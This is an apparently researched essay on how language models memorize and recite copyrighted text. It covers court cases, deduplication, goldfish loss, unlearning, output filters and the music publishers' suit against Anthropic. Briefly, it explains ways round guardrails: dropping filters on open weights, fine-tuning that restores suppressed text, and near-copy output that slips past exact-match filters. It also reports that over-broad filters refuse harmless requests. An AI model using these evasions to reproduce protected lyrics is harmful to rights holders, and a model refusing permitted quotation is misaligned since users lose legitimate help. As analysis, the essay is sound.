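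The Munich court would probably be less troubled by the one-in-a-thousand passage, since it did not accept that varying answers showed the lyrics were absent. Lemley and Cooper's test has the advantage of excluding text that no ordinary user would receive. However, under this test, whether a model contains a copy depends on the skill of researchers. A model released in 2024 could, with its weights unchanged, first count as containing a copy in 2027 because somebody had found a better way to search it. Lemley and Cooper accept this consequence, but they would prefer a law based only on what a model outputs.

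Other lawyers would also give more weight to output. Edward Lee, a law professor who runs the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), thinks plaintiffs should have to prove memorization by producing an infringing output. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), Haviv and colleagues go further and doubt that extraction shows what is in the weights, because the results depend so heavily on the prompt. They compare it with reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. Lemley and Cooper reply that a brain scan needs a second system to turn the signal into a picture, whereas the model being tested writes the text itself. That seems right, provided the tester has ruled out the prompt as the source of the words.

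### A novel that no prompt can reach

Suppose a model's weights hold an entire novel, but no prompt can bring out a sentence of it. If regurgitation is a defect only when it is easy to prompt, this model does not have the defect, even though it has memorized as much as a model that recites the novel on demand.

If a model could predict every token of a novel with near certainty from the tokens before it, anyone with the book and unrestricted access to the model could type in one page and get the next. A novel that no prompt can bring out must therefore be memorized less firmly, or something must prevent users from extracting it.

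Weakly held text is common. For some books, Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token passage as memorized if its probability was around 10⁻²¹, which is an average of only about 38% per token (0.38⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻²¹). A model that knows a page this well can guess its words far better than those of an unfamiliar page, but it has no realistic chance of reciting it. Similarly, Kuhbandner's readers could pick the original word over a synonym more often than chance but could not have recited a paragraph. Nobody would call their memory defective or say they owed the author money, and it is hard to see why a model's weakly held novel is any different.

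Blocked text is stored in the model, but most people can't get it out. Suppose the model outputs the full novel only after a password of forty random characters that one engineer knows. For everyone else, the model behaves as if it had never seen the book. But the engineer can print the novel at will, so the weights contain it, as a locked file would. If the engineer posts the password online, millions of people could have the novel by evening because they can now make the request, even though the weights haven't changed.

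The law has not settled whether a copy that nobody can access infringes copyright. Lemley and Cooper suggest that courts might dismiss such a copy as too trivial, though this would extend the existing rule, and they mention an appeals court's remark that storing material no one can access is unlikely to infringe. But the American statute also covers copies from which a work can be "reproduced", and a company that duplicates the weights also duplicates any works they contain. A strict reading could therefore make each duplicate a new infringement of the unread novel in the weights. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the novel would presumably not count as a copy if no machine could ever make it perceptible.

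In practice, nobody can know that a model will never recite a text, only that the prompts tried so far have failed. Lemley and Cooper describe research in which further training on some books led models to recite other books that they had learned earlier but had not been reciting. Anyone can further train a model whose weights are public, so its developer has to consider how people might change the model as well as what they might type into it. Some companies that keep their weights private also sell customers the ability to train their own version.

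If the novel could never come out of the model, its author would lose no sales and no reader would gain anything. The only remaining objection would be that storing it wastes space. Researchers quoted by Lemley and Cooper once estimated that verbatim memorized text took up about 10% of a model's capacity.

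## Suppressing the output or removing the memory

A developer who doesn't want a model to recite a song can act at three points. Prevention happens before or during training and keeps the model from memorizing the song. Removal comes later and erases the song from the weights. Suppression leaves the weights unchanged and blocks the words before they reach a user. These methods address different complaints, though people often treat them as weaker and stronger versions of the same fix.

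| Complaint | Does suppression deal with it? | Does prevention or removal? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives fans a lyric without a licence | Yes, while the filter works | Yes |
| The weights are themselves an unlicensed copy | No | Yes |
| Anyone can download the weights and question them | No, because users can leave out the filter | Yes |
| A request for an invented phone number returns a real one | Only if the filter has a list of private numbers | Yes |
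| A lyric comes back with invented lines | Yes, by refusing the request | No, the model would invent more |

Courts have disagreed about the second complaint. Judge Alsup gave Anthropic credit for its filters, but under the Munich ruling the lyrics in the weights were already copies, so a filter would not have been enough. A company that wanted to block private numbers, like the phone number, would have to keep a list of them, which would be more dangerous than the model.

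### Fewer copies in the training data

Repetition accounts for much of what models memorize, so the simplest form of prevention is to delete repeated text before training. This is called deduplication, and it usually has two stages. First, a program removes exact copies by calculating a short fingerprint from each document and keeping one document per fingerprint. Then it removes near-copies by cutting each document into short, overlapping runs of words and comparing the runs. If two documents share more than a set proportion of their runs, say 80%, it deletes one of them.

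Deduplication greatly reduces memorization, but it compares whole documents, and a lyric is often only a small part of one. Suppose two fan sites print the same 250-word song, each beside 600 words of menus and comments. Counting the song once, the pages share 250 words out of 1,450, or about 17%, so a program that treats pages as duplicates only above 80% overlap keeps both.

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024), which reports the Stanford experiments on Pythia, shows that memorization can survive deduplication. The Pythia models it used were trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, yet the one with 6.9 billion weights could still complete some of the 5,000 training passages that the researchers sampled. About 94% of the passages it had memorized appeared at least once in every five million training examples.

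A developer can also leave a work out of the training data altogether. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Swiss team behind Apertus did this for whole websites. Many site owners use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. The team applied these instructions, as they stood in January 2025, to older copies of the web as well, so it removed pages even if the owner had objected only after they were copied. This respects the site owner's wishes, but it doesn't remove a song that somebody else has posted on a site without such a file.

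### Leaving gaps in what the model learns

Another kind of prevention accepts that some copies will get through and changes what the model learns from each one. Hans and colleagues proposed it in 2024 under the name goldfish loss, after the fish with the proverbially short memory. (A loss is the number that training tries to make smaller.) It works like this:

1. The model reads a training passage in the normal way and gives a probability to each token that comes next.
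2. A fixed rule marks some of the tokens as gaps, for example one in four.
3. When the program adjusts the weights, it ignores the model's predictions for the gaps. The model still reads those tokens as context for the ones after them.
4. If the model later tries to recite the passage, it can rely on its training for most tokens but has to guess each gap. A wrong guess usually sends the rest of the text somewhere else.

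The formula differs from the ordinary one only in which tokens it counts:

goldfish loss = −(1 ÷ number of tokens kept) × the sum, over the tokens kept, of log P(token | everything before it)

A 50-token passage with one gap in every four tokens has 12 or 13 gaps. Suppose the model remembers every other token perfectly and guesses each gap correctly 70% of the time, because ordinary English makes many words easy to guess. Its chance of producing all 50 tokens is

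0.7^12.5 ≈ 0.012

or about 1%. For 100 tokens, the chance falls to roughly one in 7,500.

The gaps have to fall in the same places whenever the passage appears. If the program chose new gaps for each copy, then after ten copies only about one token in a million would have been a gap every time, and the model would have had a chance to learn all the others. The program therefore uses a function that turns the preceding tokens into a number, always the same number for the same tokens, and makes the next token a gap if that number falls in a chosen range.

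This method works for identical copies but less well for copies that differ slightly. Apertus uses the preceding 50 tokens to decide where each gap goes, so one mistyped word can move any gap in the 50 tokens after it. A model can then learn from one version of a lyric the words left out of another. Liu and colleagues showed, with their damaged copies of a blog post, that a model can piece together a text from versions that each have errors in different places. Deduplication also has trouble with near-copies, especially inside longer pages, so combining the two methods leaves much of the problem unsolved. Song lyrics are likely to be affected because fans retype and misremember them.

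### What Apertus gained and what it cost

Hernández-Cano and colleagues used goldfish loss to train models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, leaving only one token in 50 out of the loss. The models recalled book passages no better than unseen text, even when the passages had appeared 128 times in training.

That is better than the arithmetic predicts. With one gap in 50 tokens and a 70% chance of guessing it, a model that had memorized everything else would still complete a 50-token passage 70% of the time, but a 500-token passage only about 3% of the time. Gaps this sparse should therefore protect a chapter much better than a song's chorus. The amount of training text may be part of the explanation, since Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies is memorized less strongly in a larger body of data. The method might therefore give less protection in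 a smaller training run.

Leaving out tokens seems to have reduced the model's ability only slightly, though the effect is hard to isolate. Omitting one token in 50 removes about 300 billion of the 15 trillion predictions that the model could have learned from. The developers chose that rate after trials and report that it did no harm to later performance. In a test with a smaller model, their complete recipe needed 30% to 40% fewer tokens than a standard design to reach the same training loss. But that recipe also included a new optimizer and other changes that improved results by themselves, so the test can't show that leaving out tokens did no harm.

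Comparisons with other models don't settle the question either. The 70-billion-weight Apertus scored 65.2% on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.9%. But Apertus differs from Llama in many ways besides goldfish loss. About 40% of its training text was in languages other than English, its developers excluded every site that had opted out, and they suspect that they set the learning rate, one of the main training settings, too low. On several multilingual tests, it did better than any other model with fully public training data. Goldfish loss probably explains little of the ten-point difference on MMLU, but it could have had a small effect.

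Prevention also comes too late for models that already exist, so a developer who objects to the text stored in one has to find a way to erase that text.

### Erasing a text afterwards

Researchers call this unlearning. The most direct method trains the model in reverse on the passage to be forgotten, lowering the probability of each correct next token, while training it normally on other text to protect its general ability. Other methods identify and switch off the neurons that matter most for reproducing a passage.

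To find out why such methods struggle, Huang and colleagues used the pairs of Pythia models mentioned earlier, which differed only in whether their training data included some inserted passages. The passages were 256 tokens long and came from web pages published after the Pile was collected.

After seeing a passage once, the 6.9-billion-weight model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it in a row. The researchers also looked at the rare-looking passages in their earlier sample that the model seemed to have memorized. More than half were templates, such as standard notices in which only a name or number changes, and others were near-copies of common texts or simple sequences, so a developer would have nothing to erase in these cases.

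Better models memorized more from the same amount of repetition. The researchers inserted the passages into training after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps, and models further along in training could reproduce longer stretches after the same number of exposures. A model with 2.8 billion weights also memorized more after 20 exposures than one with 160 million did after 40. A level of repetition that is safe for one generation of models may therefore not be safe for the next.

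The researchers then tested whether a memorized passage sits in a particular part of the model. While the model was reciting, they replaced its internal state for one word of the prompt with the state from an unrelated text, and checked whether the next token changed. Only some tokens of the passage depended on the prompt, whereas all of them should have if the prompt unlocked a stored copy. The share of dependent tokens fell as the passage went on, and the model produced the other tokens with its ordinary knowledge of English.

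A developer therefore can't stop the model from writing "much" after "thank you very" in the opening of Harry Potter without making it worse at using that phrase elsewhere. The parts of the memory specific to the novel are spread over many words and layers, so the developer can't remove them by editing a single place in the model.

Unsurprisingly, then, unlearning often failed when Huang and colleagues tested it. The methods left much of the memorized wording in place and made the models worse at ordinary text. These 2024 tests used Pythia models, which are tiny by current standards. If memorization is more closely tied to general ability in better models, as the researchers argue, unlearning should be harder in today's models, but the Pythia results can't confirm that.

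Merullo and colleagues later edited language models' weights without choosing which texts to remove (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025). They ranked components of the weights by how much the models' predictions depend on them across all kinds of text, and removed the ones that few texts share. This suppressed recitation better than a recent unlearning method did, with less damage to general prediction. The edited models could still reason about text in the prompt, but they became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a source, which suggests that these abilities use some of the same specialized components as recitation.

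It is hard to check whether unlearning has worked. Suppose it cuts the extraction probability of a 50-token passage from 50% to one in a million. Someone who tries a thousand times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the passage, so nearly every tester would conclude that it was gone. Yet the model would still be far more likely to produce it than a passage of the same length that was not in its training data. The text may have been suppressed inside the weights rather than removed. The proper test is to compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the passage, like the control models in the Stanford experiments. The only sure way to get such a model is to train again without the text. Training Apertus took up to 4,096 processors and 15 trillion tokens, and no company will repeat a run of that size each time a songwriter objects.

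### Stopping the words on the way out

Most companies rely on suppression, training the model to refuse and filtering its answers, because it is cheap and they can change it after release.

In refusal training, developers collect requests that the model should decline, pair them with polite refusals, and adjust the weights until the model tends to answer that way. This depends on the model recognizing the request, which GPT-3.5 Turbo did much less often for Chinese songs than for English ones. A refusal also may not last, as Ahmed and colleagues found with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later fine-tuning can bring back text that a developer has suppressed.

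An output filter is a separate program that compares a model's answer, as it is being written, with a collection of protected text and stops the answer when too long a passage matches. It works however the user phrased the request, but it can miss near copies. In 2023 Ippolito and colleagues blocked exact matches while a model was writing, and Huang and colleagues note that variants of the memorized texts still came out. For example, if a filter stops any run of ten words that is identical to a song, a model that gets every ninth word wrong will never set it off. The user still gets 89% of the words, about the same share that JB recalled of *Paradise Lost* without rehearsing.

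The developer could set a lower limit or allow for small differences, but then the filter would catch more harmless text. By Aerni and colleagues' figures, a filter that stopped every run of 100 characters also found on the web would interrupt about one ordinary answer in forty, often because of a stock phrase or a legitimate quotation. A filter set at 1,000 characters would rarely interrupt an ordinary answer, but it would let through a four-line chorus of perhaps 160 characters.

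A collection limited to protected works would do better than one covering the whole web, but someone has to decide what belongs in it. A poem's text doesn't show when its author died, whether the company has bought a licence, or why the user wants it. A student who quotes four lines of a song in an essay about it may be well within the law, but gets the same refusal as a karaoke bar asking for the lyrics.

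Refusals of harmless requests are easy to overlook because nobody sues over them. *LLMs and Memorization* (Mueller et al., 2024) looked for them by comparing how chatbots treated copyrighted and public-domain books. The models differed greatly in how well they told the two apart. A company worried about lawsuits has good reason to prefer a filter that blocks too much, since wrongly refusing to quote a psalm only mildly annoys a user.

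### The music publishers and Anthropic

In the dispute over Claude and song lyrics, the two sides had to put the terms of suppression in writing. In October 2023, eight music publishing companies, including Concord, ABKCO and several belonging to Universal, sued Anthropic over 500 songs (now 499). They asked the court for a preliminary injunction requiring Anthropic to keep the measures it had introduced against infringing output and to stop using their lyrics to train future models.

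The sides settled the first part themselves. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Eumi Lee signed on January 2, 2025, Anthropic agreed to the following:

- It will keep its guardrails on its current models and products, and apply similar ones to the text going into and coming out of new ones.
- It may change the guardrails as long as the changes don't materially weaken them.
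- If the publishers report in writing that lyrics are getting through, it will investigate, and then either explain when and how it will fix the problem or state plainly that it won't.

The publishers can go back to the judge if they don't like the answer. The agreement sets no figure for how many lyrics may get through, so it relies on the publishers to keep testing. Anthropic admitted no fault.

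In March 2025, the judge refused the second part of the publishers' request, which concerned training. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* notes that her order dealt only with training because the agreement already covered outputs. According to Music Business Worldwide, she found that money could make up for any harm. While the case continues, the publishers have an agreement to suppress outputs but no order restricting training.

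In March 2026 the publishers asked the judge to rule on the main questions without a trial. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that their investigators asked Claude directly for the lyrics and got exact or nearly exact copies for all 499 songs. Claude also produced lyrics in response to dozens of less direct requests. In Chen and colleagues' tests, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused every request for an English song. The publishers' investigators presumably tested other models or an earlier stage of the guardrails.

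The publishers say that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that it could supply them on request, and that it adopted guardrails only after the fact. They also quote chief executive Dario Amodei's testimony that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is against the law. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic replied in April that it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them. It argued that the lyrics came in with ordinary web text, that training on them is fair use, and that the person who types the request is the one who infringes. The Munich court took the opposite view of who infringes when the request is simple. Anthropic added that many of the examples came from the publishers' own agents.

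Guardrails have been useful evidence for both sides. A company can cite them to show that it tried to prevent copying, but building a lyrics filter also shows that it knows people ask for lyrics. In October 2025 Judge Lee let the publishers go ahead with claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' infringement, and Complete Music Update's headline credited the ruling to Anthropic's own guardrails. The publishers dropped those claims the following April.

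The judge heard arguments on October 21, 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that she seemed open to the fair-use defence for training and thought that even some outputs mixing existing lyrics might qualify. At another hearing later in the month, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the types of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), updated on October 24, listed no ruling.

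The publishers had opened a second case in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs, accusing Anthropic of using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download pirated lyrics (Bloomberg Law, *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim*, 2026). On November 4 a judge dismissed claims against the company and Amodei but allowed the publishers to rewrite them (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). The piracy claim against the company itself probably survives, because Anthropic had asked the judge to dismiss only the claims about outputs and about removing copyright notices (PayAuthors, *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting*, 2026).

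If the publishers win on outputs alone, better guardrails and a payment would deal with the complaint. The publishers say that if they win on training, Anthropic can buy a licence or stop training on their songs. Neither would remove the lyrics from the models that people use now. If a judge ordered Anthropic to erase them, the record of unlearning suggests that it might be unable to do so, or to prove that it had.

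### If exact recall went altogether

If a developer could perfectly remove the wording of everything a model had read and keep the meaning, most users wouldn't notice for a while. A chatbot with web access could look up the Gettysburg Address and quote it correctly, with a link so users could check it. That is arguably better than reciting it from memory, and people do the same when they use a song sheet.

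The losses would appear where the model has no web access or doesn't realize it should look something up. Many people run open models on their own computers, some because they can't or don't want to send their questions elsewhere. Without exact recall, such a model asked for the 23rd Psalm would probably blend several translations into a version that appears in no Bible. It would reproduce a standard software licence in roughly the right legal English, and a programmer might not notice that it had changed "may" to "must". For a reader who trusts the wording, small errors in texts like these are worse than a refusal.

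Some useful abilities also depend on exact recall. Programmers need the precise name of a command, for example. Merullo and colleagues' edited models did worse at arithmetic, perhaps because a model largely has to memorize multiplication tables. People disagree about whether memorizing helps a model generalize, but even someone who thinks it doesn't might want to keep the tables.

The Apertus team applies Goldfish loss to every text alike. The Address has about 360 tokens and would have about seven gaps, so on the earlier assumptions a model would recite it perfectly about 8% of the time. But a developer who marks the gaps while loading the training data, as the Apertus team does, could skip that step for texts on a list, such as old poems, scripture in translations that are free to use, laws and common licences.

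An exemption list of this kind would be much easier to keep than the list an output filter needs. The filter's list has to include every song and private number that the model must not repeat, because protected text gets out if an entry is missing. An exemption list needs only the texts that people want word for word, perhaps a few thousand, and the model would have to look up any poem that was left off. Somebody would still have to decide which poets a model can recite. At present that seems to depend, by accident, on which poets school anthologies include, and a committee might be no more likely to include James Madison Bell.
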